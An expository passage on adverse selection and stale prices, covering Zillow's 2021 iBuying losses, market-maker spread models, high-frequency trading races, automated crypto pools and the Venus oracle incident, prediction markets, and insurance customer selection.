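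Basic features such as size and age, together with the postal area and quarter, explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved, and 68% when none was. The researchers infer that ordinary buyers consider things the algorithms miss. But the gap also appears when iBuyers sell, even though an ordinary buyer can then walk round the house before agreeing a price. Part of the gap probably arises because iBuyers deal in fairly new, standard homes, whose prices are easier to explain whoever sets them.

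The iBuyers' choice of homes is better evidence that they worried about adverse selection. The researchers used sales from 2006 to 2012, before any iBuyer existed, to find which kinds of house a simple pricing formula prices least accurately. The iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price. Among the homes they did buy, they earned lower returns on the harder-to-price ones, although other owners earned more on such homes.

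The lower returns suggest adverse selection, because unbiased pricing errors would not lower the average return. They are not conclusive, because the iBuyers also took longer to resell these houses, and a slower sale reduces the annualised return even if the house has no hidden flaw.

### A model of the iBuyer's market

Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market to find out what limits the business, and chose its parameters to match the 2018 data. Owners who want to move can list their house and wait, or sell quickly to an iBuyer for less. Half of these owners are impatient. About 11% of the houses have a hidden flaw that costs money to fix. The owner knows about the flaw, and an ordinary buyer finds it through a thorough inspection, but the iBuyer sees only an imperfect signal of whether the house is good or bad.

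Adverse selection arises because owners of sound and flawed houses have different alternatives to the same offer. The owner of a sound house could list it and get the full price, while the owner of a flawed house would have to pay for the repair first or accept a lower price. An offer based on a good signal is therefore worth more to the owner of the flawed house. If the iBuyer lowers its offers to cover the losses, owners of sound houses drop out first, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

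In the calibrated model, the iBuyer has about 5% of the market. If it couldn't tell sound houses from flawed ones at all, its share would be just over 1%. It can't take more time to tell them apart, because sellers use it for its speed. Taking ten more days to complete a purchase would cut its share to below 1%, and if it took 90 days, almost nobody would use it. Renting out the houses until they sold would raise its share to about 14%, because empty houses earn nothing and small leaks in them go unnoticed.

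The hidden flaw in the calibrated model costs only $1,490, and the signal misclassifies a flawed house as a good one just 0.3% of the time. The researchers inferred both figures, rather than measuring them directly, from how much price variation a formula leaves unexplained and how quickly iBuyers' market share falls as houses become harder to price. The figures also describe houses that the companies had already picked for being easy to value, so errors on other houses could be much larger.

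### Why a fast market makes selection worse

In the model, a very fast market almost eliminates the iBuyer's business, even though the houses it buys resell quickly. When a listing takes 90 days to sell, an impatient owner may give up several thousand dollars to sell to the iBuyer in 15. If a listing takes only about 30 days, the iBuyer saves the owner just two weeks, and hardly anyone with a sound house will accept a discount for that. Owners of flawed houses still have a reason to sell to the iBuyer, since its offer is not reduced for the flaw. Its market share falls almost to zero, and about 80% of the houses it buys after a good signal turn out to be flawed.

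The iBuyer's estimates are no worse than before, but the discount that owners will accept for a quick sale has changed. A change in this discount also turned a profit into a loss in the earlier house example. A very slow market increases adverse selection too, because the iBuyer has to hold each empty house for longer. It therefore offers less, and owners of sound houses turn to ordinary buyers.

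If the signal is as accurate as in the rest of the model, only about one good-looking house in 2,700 has a hidden flaw. Flawed houses can make up most of the purchases only if owners of sound ones have almost entirely stopped selling to the iBuyer, so the 80% figure applies to a company that buys very little.

Buchak and colleagues use this result to explain why Zillow's expansion went wrong. In June 2021, the median listing found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. (Sales take some weeks more to complete, so the real market was still slower than the simulated one.) The model implies that an iBuyer should shrink when houses sell this quickly, but Zillow expanded.

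The argument supports their advice better than it explains the size of the loss. Zillow bought more houses than ever by offering more, which would have attracted owners of sound houses as well as flawed ones. If every home it bought in the third quarter had contained a hidden flaw costing $1,490, the total would have been about $14 million, but Zillow wrote off $304 million. Selection could account for a large share of that only if the flaws Zillow missed were far more expensive than those in the model.

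### Zillow Offers in 2021

In 2019, Zillow set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month within five years. It hoped to profit from fees and related services rather than from the difference between purchase and sale prices. While the service was growing, it aimed to keep its return on each home, after costs but before interest, within two percentage points of zero. This left little margin to absorb losses from adverse selection. In the earlier house example, an agent that aimed for 2% instead of 5% would lose 0.3% on each house before fees.

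Zillow's own figures show how quickly the business grew in 2021.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end | Return on homes sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 | 5.5% |
| Second | 3,805 | about 2,100 | 3,142 | 5.8% |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 | not comparable, because of the write-down |

In the first quarter, Zillow's offers were too low because house prices were rising faster than its model predicted. As a result, it made more than it intended on each home and bought fewer homes than it had planned. In May, the chief financial officer told investors that the company was refining its models to catch up with prices.

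Drawing on press reports and interviews with former employees, shareholders alleged in their complaint that Zillow started a programme called "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up with Opendoor. Zillow allegedly added up to 7% to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had produced, rather than relying on a better estimate. One former employee put the average increase across the country at 7% to 8% by July. Another, who priced homes, recalled a $75,000 addition to a house valued at $800,000, and said that about one offer in ten had an addition at first and nine in ten by September. Staff who complained that Zillow was overpaying were reportedly told that the system was working as intended.

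The witnesses disagreed about what the additions were. One said that Zillow left the algorithm unchanged and added the increases to its output. The analyst believed that the additions were meant to reflect expected prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but could give no specific basis for this. If the analyst was right, the additions were themselves a forecast, and managers were trusting a bad part of the model more than overruling it.

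Repairs were another bottleneck. The shareholders alleged that Zillow cut the work it ordered and the rates it paid until contractors refused the jobs. A former manager in the Southeast said about 1,000 homes in one market needed work by September, compared with the normal level of about 300 at a time. Zillow publicly blamed shortages of labour and supplies.

On October 18, Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year. Two weeks later, it announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes it sold. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021)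 describes a Bank of America report on more than 300 of the homes that Zillow had put up for sale. The report concluded that the company had left itself exposed to even a mild cooling of the market.

Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes that it had not yet bought but was still committed to buying after it stopped making new offers. It held about 9,800 homes at the end of the third quarter, and when it announced the closure it owned or had contracted to buy 18,000, according to RealTrends (2022). The homes then resold faster than analysts had expected, and by February 2022 the company had found buyers or agreed other terms for more than 85% of those it was selling off.

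The shareholders sued over what Zillow had told investors, not over the quality of its pricing. In August, Zillow had credited its record purchases to stronger pricing models and customer demand, without mentioning any manual price increases. A district court let the shareholders sue as a class in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in September 2025. Neither court decided whether the allegations were true. On appeal, Zillow argued that the manual increases had come to light only after the period covered by the lawsuit, but this argument did not deny that they were used. The appeals court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, and Zillow then took it to the Supreme Court. None of these rulings established how much Project Ketchup, or anything else, contributed to the losses.

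### How many sellers accepted?

If sellers chose the offers that were too high, acceptances should have risen. *Zillow Exits iBuying* (2021) quotes a shareholder letter in which Zillow did give "higher-than-anticipated conversion rates" as one reason for the failure. In an earlier letter, Zillow had used "conversion rates" to mean the share of owners requesting an offer who went on to sign an agreement.

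A more precise version of the claim is that the acceptance rate reached 74%, against a target of about 50%. These figures have no traceable original source, and Zillow's announcement of the closure doesn't include an acceptance rate. They are plausible, since a bias of three points raised acceptances from 50% to 73% in the earlier house example, but that similarity doesn't confirm them. Even if they are correct, a higher acceptance rate wouldn't explain why the offers were too high.

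### Four explanations for the loss

Zillow's explanation was that house prices had become too difficult to forecast. This has some merit, because other iBuyers had trouble too. Zillow analyzed the four largest iBuyers, including itself, and found that their markup on homes resold in the third quarter of 2021 was significantly lower than in previous quarters. Uncertainty alone should produce errors in both directions, and Zillow's offers were too low in the first quarter and too high in the third.

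The errors did not cancel out, because Zillow bought five times as many homes when its offers were too high as when they were too low. If it had underpaid by 5% on the 1,856 homes of the first quarter and overpaid by 5% on the 9,680 of the third, the average error over the two quarters would be zero, but the average over the homes would be an overpayment of 3.4%. Some of the difference in volume must have arisen because owners could refuse low offers, and to that extent the loss involved selection, even if no seller knew anything about a particular house that Zillow didn't. But Zillow was also hiring and expanding, so it would have bought more homes in the third quarter even if the same share of owners had accepted its offers.

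The alleged price increases are large enough to have done serious damage, but they do not explain the whole loss. The homes Zillow sold in the first quarter returned 5.5%. If it had paid 7% more for them, it would have lost about 1.5%, still within its target range. The write-down was about 8% of the price. These measures are only roughly comparable, but something else evidently cost Zillow several more percentage points. The most likely cause is that by the summer it could no longer count on the rapid price growth that had improved its earlier results. Raising offers during a boom is much more expensive if price growth slows before the houses are resold.

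Delayed repairs probably cost less. The shareholders averaged three estimates of the cost of holding an empty house and got $208 a day. At that rate, an extra month for the 9,700 homes they counted in Zillow's inventory would cost about $60 million, or a fifth of the write-down. A delay can cost more than this if prices fall in the meantime, and Zillow blamed its low third-quarter revenue on a lack of renovation and resale capacity. But late repairs cannot explain why Zillow had paid more for the homes than it now expected to sell them for, and they would have cost just as much if the sellers had been chosen at random.

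The evidence for adverse selection between individual houses is mostly circumstantial. Sellers knew things that the algorithm did not, the market was fast, and more sellers accepted than Zillow expected, but all of this would also be true if Zillow's offers had been too high by the same amount on every house. The Sacramento agents' advice doesn't settle the matter, because they told clients that Zillow was paying above the market, not that it had overlooked something about a particular house. Selection of this kind very likely occurred, given what Buchak and colleagues found on hard-to-price homes, but nobody has shown that it was large. Zillow's decision to raise its offers and the slowing market together explain more of what happened.

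One could separate the causes using Zillow's records of the algorithm's estimate for every offer, any amount added to it, the owner's answer, the repair dates, and the house's eventual sale price, whether or not it sold through Zillow. If only one cause was at work, the records should match one row of this table.

| Sole cause | Offers that owners refused | Homes bought without an addition | Homes repaired and resold on time |
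|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast of prices | As overpriced as accepted ones | Overpriced | Sold at a loss |
| Managers' additions | As overpriced as accepted ones with the same addition | Priced about right | Sold at a loss |
| Repair delays | Priced about right | Priced about right | Little or no loss |
| Sellers' knowledge of their house | Less overpriced than accepted ones | Overpriced | Sold at a loss |

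Comparing refused and accepted offers would work only within the same neighbourhood and week. Otherwise, a local fall in prices would be mistaken for sellers' private knowledge about their houses, because it makes old estimates too generous and so attracts more sellers. The additions to offers should be easier to study. If the former analyst remembers correctly, they spread from a tenth of offers to nine-tenths over several months, so Zillow must have bought many similar homes with and without them. A fair comparison would still have to allow for how the company chose which offers to raise.

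### Opendoor

Opendoor faced the same fast market as Zillow, and sellers could likewise refuse its offers, but it increased its purchases. RISMedia reports that it bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up 79% on the previous quarter, and sold just under 6,000. Its stock therefore grew by about 9,000 homes, while Zillow's grew by about 6,600. Buchak and colleagues suggest that other iBuyers cut back their purchases in late 2021, but Opendoor did not do so in the third quarter.

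The clearer difference was in price. According to *Zillow Exits iBuying*, Opendoor and Offerpad began paying less in July as the market cooled, while Zillow kept paying high prices. The article's chart has no price scale, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. Zillow had also earned lower gross margins than its rivals since it started, which suggests that it was worse at the business in other ways. Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow and stayed in the market, so it's hard to blame Zillow's failure on a fast market alone.

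*Zillow Exits iBuying* noted at the time that Zillow's departure also gave Opendoor some room to offer less and charge more. An owner with one fewer potential cash buyer will accept a larger discount, and in the earlier house example a larger discount reduces the cost of selection. The article also warned that Opendoor's record margins owed much to rising house prices.

They did not last. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and prices fell in many of the cities where it bought homes. That figure covers the whole company for a year, so it is not directly comparable with Zillow's write-downs, but it supports part of Zillow's explanation for leaving. An iBuyer that had lowered its offers in time in 2021 could still lose heavily a year later, because prices could fall before it sold the houses it had bought.

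## Market makers and smart contracts that trade at old prices

An iBuyer makes one offer on a house and waits days for an answer. A market maker quotes two prices, a bid at which it will buy and a higher ask at which it will sell, and anyone may trade at either. It earns the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. Its prices can go out of date in a fraction of a second, and some of the programs that now make markets cannot withdraw an old price.

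### A quote as a free option

Suppose a share is worth about $100, and a dealer offers to buy it at $99 or sell it at $101. *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) treats these quotes as a pair of options. An option gives its holder the right to trade at a fixed price without having to use it. Someone who hears news before the dealer has the right to sell at $99 (a put) and to buy at $101 (a call). If the value jumps to $103 before the dealer changes the quote, this informed trader buys at $101 and gains $2. If the value moves by less than a dollar, the informed trader does nothing. Investors normally pay for options, but the dealer provides these for free and has to recover their cost from customers who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

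The options are worth more the longer the quote stands. Suppose the value changes by a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of $1, before the dealer next updates the quote. The first trader to see the new value gains 17 cents on average. If the standard deviation is $2, the average gain is 79 cents. Quadrupling the time between updates typically doubles the standard deviation of the price change, so it costs the dealer almost five times as much.

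In Copeland and Galai's model, the spread therefore widens with the variance of the price. It narrows in busier markets.

### Bid and ask prices when some traders know more

Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* how wide the spread has to be when the dealer can't tell informed customers from the rest. In a simple version of their example, an asset is worth either 0 or 1, with equal odds. A fraction k of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 1 and sell if it is worth 0. The others buy or sell with equal probability, whatever the value.

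If the asset is worth 1, the next customer buys with probability k + (1 − k)/2, or (1 + k)/2. If it is worth 0, all the informed traders sell, and the probability of a purchase is only (1 − k)/2. Both values were equally likely to begin with, so after a purchase, the probability that the asset is worth 1 is (1 + k)/2. This is also its expected value. A dealer who charges less loses money, and competition prevents the dealer from charging more. The same reasoning for a sale gives the bid:

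ask = (1 + k)/2

bid = (1 − k)/2

The spread equals k, the fraction of informed traders. Glosten and Milgrom require that the dealer not regret a trade after making it, so each price already accounts for what the customer's decision reveals. Most bidders in the company game failed to make this adjustment.

Now suppose a dealer set an ask of 0.55 and a bid of 0.45 for k = 0.1, but k has since risen to 0.3, perhaps because some people have seen an upcoming earnings report. When a customer buys, the asset is now worth 0.65 on average, so the dealer loses an average of 0.10 by selling it for 0.55. The dealer loses the same amount when it buys at the bid.

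| Informed traders | Average loss to them, per trade | Average gain from other traders, per trade | Result per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | −0.10 |

The dealer's initial estimate of the asset's value, 0.5, is correct in both rows. Only its estimate of who is trading is out of date. The number of trades doesn't change, and across many assets, purchases and sales still balance.

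The outdated k also makes the dealer slow to learn from its customers. After one purchase, the dealer raises its estimate of the value to 0.55 instead of the correct 0.65. If the next customer buys too, the dealer charges 0.60 for something worth 0.78 on average. The losses therefore come mostly from runs of orders in the same direction.

In this example, uninformed traders accept any price. Glosten and Milgrom also consider traders who refuse a bad one. If uninformed traders' personal valuations range evenly from zero to twice the expected value, the ask becomes 1/2 + k/(2(1 − k)), where k is the share of traders who are informed. The ask is 0.56 when 10% of traders are informed and 0.71 when 30% are. At 50% it reaches 1, the most the asset can be worth, and trading stops, as in Akerlof's car market. A market that closes this way tends to stay closed, because the dealer normally learns what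 informed traders know from their trades, which have stopped. Glosten and Milgrom suggest it might help to let a dealer lose money on some trades and make it back on others, which competition normally prevents.

### Races to trade at an old price

Informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model have private knowledge. In an electronic market, a dealer can also lose money to someone who knows no more than the dealer. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, quotes for funds that track the same index are out of date, and every professional trader can see it. The dealer sends a message to cancel its quote, while other firms send orders to trade at the old price.

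Exchanges process messages one at a time, so when news makes a dealer's price out of date, the result depends on whether the dealer's cancellation or a rival's order arrives first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes dealers' losses to this rule. If the dealer is one of six equally fast firms reacting to the news, it cancels in time in only one race out of six on average. A firm that is a millionth of a second faster than its rivals can win nearly every time. Firms therefore spend heavily on microwave links between cities and office space next to exchanges, although investors gain nothing from prices adjusting a few microseconds sooner.

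Ordinary market records contain only successful orders, so researchers could not see who had lost a race, or even that there had been one. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These include orders that arrived after a quote was gone and cancellations that arrived after someone had already traded.

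"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, to trade at or cancel old prices in the shares of each company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume.

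The average race was worth only about £2, but races added up to roughly £1,000 a day in each company's stock. About a fifth of races lost money for the winner, judging by the price one second later (a comparison traders call a markout). Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against old quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance they took money from the rest of the market.

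Dealers pass these losses on by widening their spreads. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, or about £5 on a trade of £100,000 (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). They estimate that eliminating the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. Their global figure of about $5 billion a year is less certain, because it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015. The share of volume in races also depends heavily on how a race is defined, and it doubled to 44% when they counted messages up to three milliseconds apart.

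### Pools that cannot withdraw a quote

A dealer can try to cancel an outdated quote before someone trades on it, but an automated market maker cannot. It is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and it trades a pool of two assets with anyone at a price set by a formula. Members of the public deposit the assets and share the trading fees. A typical pool does not look up prices elsewhere, so its price changes only when somebody trades with it.

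Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $200,000 in dollar tokens. Under the constant-product formula, every trade must keep the product of the two holdings constant. The pool's price is the ratio of dollars to ether, here $2,000. If ether rises by 5% on other exchanges, to $2,100, traders buy ether from the pool until its price reaches $2,100. The pool then holds 97.59 ether and $204,939. It has sold 2.41 ether for $4,939, though that ether is worth $5,061 at the new price, so the traders have gained $122 at the depositors' expense.

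Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, derived a general formula for this loss. When the price rises by a small fraction r, a constant-product pool sells about r/2 of its ether. The average price it receives is halfway between the old price and the new one, so it loses about r/2 of the value of the ether it sells. Ether makes up half the pool, and the loss as a fraction of the whole pool is therefore

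1/2 × r/2 × r/2 = r²/8

A fall in price causes the same loss, because the pool then buys ether for more than it is worth. Over many small changes, the average of r² is the variance of the price, so the pool loses an eighth of the variance on average. If the price has a daily volatility (standard deviation) of 5%, the loss is 0.0025/8, or about 3 basis points a day. At that rate, the pool would lose about 11% of its value in a year. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss.

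The researchers call it loss-versus-rebalancing, because they compare the pool with an investor who makes the same trades at market prices. Suppose that ether falls back to $2,000. The pool buys back 2.41 ether for $4,939, though they are now worth only $4,820, and again holds 100 ether and $200,000. An investor who sold 2.41 ether at $2,100 and bought them back at $2,000 would have made $241, but here the traders who dealt with the pool made that money. The loss is easy to overlook because the pool seems to recover when the price does, which is why crypto traders often call such losses "impermanent".

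Some newer pools let depositors restrict their money to a range of prices. With a range from 10% below the current price to 10% above it, the formula gives a loss per dollar about 20 times as large while the price stays inside the range, or more than 0.6% a day at 5% volatility. The deposit also earns a correspondingly larger share of the fees.

Fees can more than cover the loss. Milionis and colleagues studied a large pool of ether and dollar tokens on the exchange Uniswap from August 2021 to July 2022. Fees exceeded loss-versus-rebalancing by about 8% of the pool's value a year, but depositors had an average return of −6% because the price of ether fell. Changes in that price accounted for 99.991% of the variance in their returns, so few depositors could have worked out from their balances how much they were losing to trades at old prices.

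The formula assumes that the traders who exploit old prices pay no fees and can trade at any moment. In practice they ignore price differences smaller than the fee, which reduces the loss. They also have to wait for the next block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its records about every twelve seconds.

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) compared prices in four such pools with those on Binance, a larger exchange, from June to August 2026. In trending markets, people who traded with the trend got prices 11.1 basis points better, relative to the current market price, than people who traded against it. They got better prices in all four pools, as one would expect if the pools were still offering earlier prices.

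They also calculated the benefit of updating prices every second instead of every twelve. If price changes followed a normal distribution, this would reduce the expected change between updates by 71%. In the actual data, the reduction was 84.5%, as the price did not change in 73% of seconds and moved instead in occasional larger jumps. But faster updates have a drawback. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, most of whom work at the company nuconstruct, one-second updates led to 535% more trades that exploited price differences, though each trade may take less from the pool.

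### The frozen price of LUNA

A lending contract can also lose money on an old price, because it has to value its borrowers' collateral. Users of the crypto lending platform Venus deposit one token and borrow others against it. Venus relied on price feeds from Chainlink, which supplies market prices to blockchain programs. According to Venus's own account, when the token LUNA collapsed in May 2022, its price feed hit a minimum price at about 09:20 UTC on May 12, and Chainlink suspended the feed at $0.107. The market price kept falling, but Venus continued to accept LUNA as collateral at $0.107.

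Four hours later, the Venus team noticed that LUNA was trading at about $0.01 and that suspicious accounts had deposited large amounts of it. They stopped the whole platform at about 15:15. By then, the borrowing had left a shortfall of about $14.2 million.

The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) quotes the platform's first statement, which gave a slightly lower figure. Two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. Their collateral was worth $24.6 million at the frozen price, easily enough to secure the loans, but $2.3 million at the market price. The borrowers could keep the $13.5 million and abandon the LUNA. Assuming they could always borrow the same proportion of the recorded value, this became profitable once LUNA's market price fell below about six cents.

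A loan of this kind gives the borrower the same free option as a dealer's quote. The borrower can in effect sell the collateral to the lender for the amount of the loan, and will do so if the collateral is worth less than the loan. Unlike Eisenberg in the Mango Markets case, these borrowers did not have to move a price themselves. The frozen feed alone could also have cost Venus money on older loans against LUNA, since it did not show that the collateral was losing value. But Venus traced the $14.2 million to the suspicious accounts, so most of the loss came from people who deposited LUNA because Venus overvalued it.

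The lending platform Blizz Finance used the same feed. Borrowers drained it of about $8.3 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*, and Blizz had no reserves to cover the loss. Venus planned to repay its shortfall over time from a $15 million risk fund. It also promised alerts for feeds that stopped or disagreed with the market, a backup feed, and a way to suspend lending against a single token automatically. Before these changes, only people could stop the loans, and they took almost six hours to do so after the feed froze.

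### Who profits in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a token's price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. Automated pools are particularly vulnerable in these markets because they hold both YES and NO tokens, and one of the two will end up worthless.

Suppose a constant-product pool starts with 1,000 YES tokens and 1,000 NO tokens, each worth 50 cents. If news raises the probability of YES to 90%, traders buy YES until the pool holds 333 YES tokens and 3,000 NO tokens, worth $600 instead of $1,000. At 99%, the pool is worth $199. If traders keep correcting its price until the result is certain, the pool ends up with only its fees.

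The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker for prediction markets that limits the operator's loss in advance. The operator chooses a number b, which determines how much people have to trade to move the price. With n possible outcomes, all equally likely at the start, the operator can lose at most b × ln n. If b is $1,000 and there are two outcomes, the maximum loss is $693.

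In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) regard the loss as a subsidy that the operator pays informed traders for revealing what they know. A company that wants to know whether a product will be ready on time might reasonably pay $693 for the answer. They show mathematically how an operator can spread the loss evenly across different prices, and control when it occurs by changing the amount of money in the pool. Their method does not eliminate the loss, so somebody still has to be willing to pay it.

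Automated market makers were central to early prediction markets, but the major platforms now use order books (*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, 2026). In an order book, market makers choose their own prices and can withdraw them. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, studied about a day of trading on one of these platforms, Polymarket, in contracts on whether bitcoin's price would rise or fall over five minutes. Across 738,393 trades worth $10.4 million, regular market makers gained $45,300 in total, while retail traders lost $66,700.

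The market makers earned little from buying at one price and selling at a higher one. Over 91% of their profit came from tokens they held until the result, and their positions paid off 56.8% of the time. Zang and colleagues argue that retail traders overpaid for one side of the bet and the market makers took the other side. To do this, market makers must keep their prices outside the range where news could make those prices too favorable to other traders. Other researchers have found that Polymarket's market makers withdraw much of their money when a five-minute contract is about to end and its result is still in doubt. An ordinary pool cannot withdraw money in this way.

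A day of five-minute bitcoin bets may not be typical, but Zang and colleagues also cite a study of 588 million Polymarket trades, in which the winning accounts likewise tended to post prices and the losing ones to accept them. In most of the cases considered so far, the party that sets the price is the one at risk, but being able to choose and withdraw prices, and having many poorly informed customers, can evidently outweigh that disadvantage.

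Some Polymarket customers are very well informed. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Gómez-Cram and colleagues analyzed 1.72 million accounts and found that 3.14% of them accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome. They identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. Of the documented insider cases, 87.5% involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date, where a person who controls or knows the timetable has an advantage.

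*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found in complete trading records that markets with wider spreads produced more accurate forecasts, which fits Glosten and Milgrom's model. The paper attributes this pattern to specialists in niche subjects, whose presence would both improve the price and force market makers to widen their spreads to protect themselves.

There is much less evidence about automated pools. Zang and colleagues use a mathematical model to predict that when a pool and an order book offer the same bet, informed traders will go to the pool, because the order book's prices leave them no profit. Their trading records include no pools.

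### Changing the rules of the market

A market maker can defend itself by quoting more cautiously, and an exchange can change its rules so that old quotes do less damage. Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, for example, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price. A market maker would usually have time to cancel its quotes after public news. If it didn't, the firms that wanted to buy at its old price would have to outbid one another, pushing the auction price up to the new value. The market maker would then sell at that price, and nobody would gain much by being a microsecond faster.

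One objection to batch auctions is that news can arrive just before an auction, when dealers have no time to react. According to *Discrete or continuous trading?*, a model of competition between fast traders, batch auctions can make trading more expensive unless they are held very often or very rarely. Dealers in this model offer to trade larger amounts in an auction, so others can profit more when the dealers' quotes go out of date.

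Economists also disagree about how often to hold the auctions. Adadurov and colleagues cite a study by Fricke and Gerig that recommends intervals of a few seconds for a typical large American share, far longer than a tenth of a second. Exchanges have a reason to resist the auctions, since they make money by selling fast connections and data.

Collecting trades into batches protects depositors only if all traders in a batch get the same price. Ethereum processes transactions in blocks, but a pool fills the orders in each block one after another. Traders pay to go first, so some of what the depositors lose goes to whoever decides the order of transactions.

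A smaller change is to delay incoming orders by a fraction of a second while letting dealers cancel at once. Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed delays between 2015 and 2019, and they found no consensus among regulators about how to respond to high-speed trading. Such a delay makes displayed prices less reliable, because a dealer may withdraw a quote while an ordinary customer's order is waiting. It can also expose dealers on other exchanges to more informed traders. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, which Adadurov and colleagues describe, these traders concentrate on the exchange without the delay.

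Batch auctions and delays offer little protection against private information, because a trader who has seen an earnings report a day early can still profit from it after waiting another tenth of a second.

The right to reject a trade, which currency dealers call "last look", can also help against private information if the dealer can recognise informed customers. The dealer who quoted for 10% informed traders when there were 30% would break even by rejecting about 74% of the informed orders and none of the others. Adadurov and colleagues estimate that a market maker that updates its prices every twelve seconds would have to reject at least 84.5% of informed orders to match the spread of one that updates every second and accepts every order. They don't claim that any real market maker can identify informed orders that accurately.

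Last look moves the free option from the customer to the dealer. The dealer can wait a moment after receiving an order, see which way the price moves, and accept only if the trade still looks profitable. If the dealer rejects the order, the customer has to trade elsewhere, often at a worse price.

Selective dealers also make trading more expensive on exchanges that accept everyone. If 30% of the traders on a public exchange are informed and private dealers attract half of the uninformed ones, the informed share on the exchange rises to 46%. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, the spread then widens from 0.30 to 0.46. Battalio and Holden found that this division of customers can last because it benefits the dealers who choose first.

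The standard automated pool has to accept every order that satisfies its formula, so it cannot use last look. Some designers accept that traders will exploit the pool's old prices, and propose to auction the right to do so, or the right to manage the pool, and give the proceeds to depositors. How much depositors recover then depends on how many bidders compete for that right.

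## Insurers and lenders whose customer pool changes

The dealer who expected 10% of traders to be informed was right about the asset but misjudged the mix of customers. Insurers and lenders are especially exposed to this error because the cost of a policy or loan depends on who takes it. An insurer can know exactly what each type of customer costs and still lose money, because its price affects which types buy.

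### When a rival takes the cheaper customers

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 800 cost it $500 a year each in claims and 200 cost $1,500. The average is $700, so a single price of $700 breaks even, leaving aside running costs. A rival then learns to recognise the cheaper group and offers only them a policy for $550. If half of the 800 accept, the insurer keeps 400 customers who cost $500 and 200 who cost $1,500, an average of $833. If it still charges $700, it loses an average of $133 per customer, or $80,000 in total. If all 800 leave, the remaining customers cost $1,500 each.

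The insurer's claims data are still correct, since each customer costs the same as before. Only its assumption about the mix of customers is out of date. If the same number of customers had left at random, the average cost would still be $700, so the whole loss comes from selection. The rival is the better-informed party here, and the customers don't need to know anything about their own risk because they only have to compare two prices.

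The obvious response is to charge $833, but this makes the rival's offer more attractive. Suppose that the cheaper customers value the trouble of switching at anything from nothing to $300, with every amount equally likely. At each new price, more of them leave:

| Insurer's price | Cheaper customers who leave, in total | Average cost of those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 50% | $833 |
| $833 | 94% | $1,318 |
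| $1,318 | 100% | $1,500 |

Economists call this a death spiral, but it doesn't always continue until all the cheaper customers have left. If customers value the trouble of switching at up to $1,000, only 15% of the cheaper ones leave at first, and the insurer breaks even again at a price of about $735, after 18% of them have left. The insurer could keep all its customers by matching the rival's $550 price for everybody, but it would lose an average of $150 per customer.

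### Separating customers through contract terms

In the example, the rival could tell the two groups apart. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modelled a market in which no insurer can. Customers in the model know their own chance of an accident, and insurers compete on both price and the amount of cover.

Suppose again that an accident costs $10,000 and that customers have either a 5% or a 15% chance of one. Each has $20,000 and values money logarithmically, so each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. All insurers sell full cover for $700 until a new insurer offers $8,000 of cover for $500. Low-risk customers prefer the new policy because they are unlikely to need the other $2,000 of cover, while high-risk customers prefer to keep full cover. The new insurer makes an average of $100 per customer, and the others begin to lose money.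 Rothschild and Stiglitz show that an insurer can use this method to draw low-risk customers away from any policy shared by both groups.

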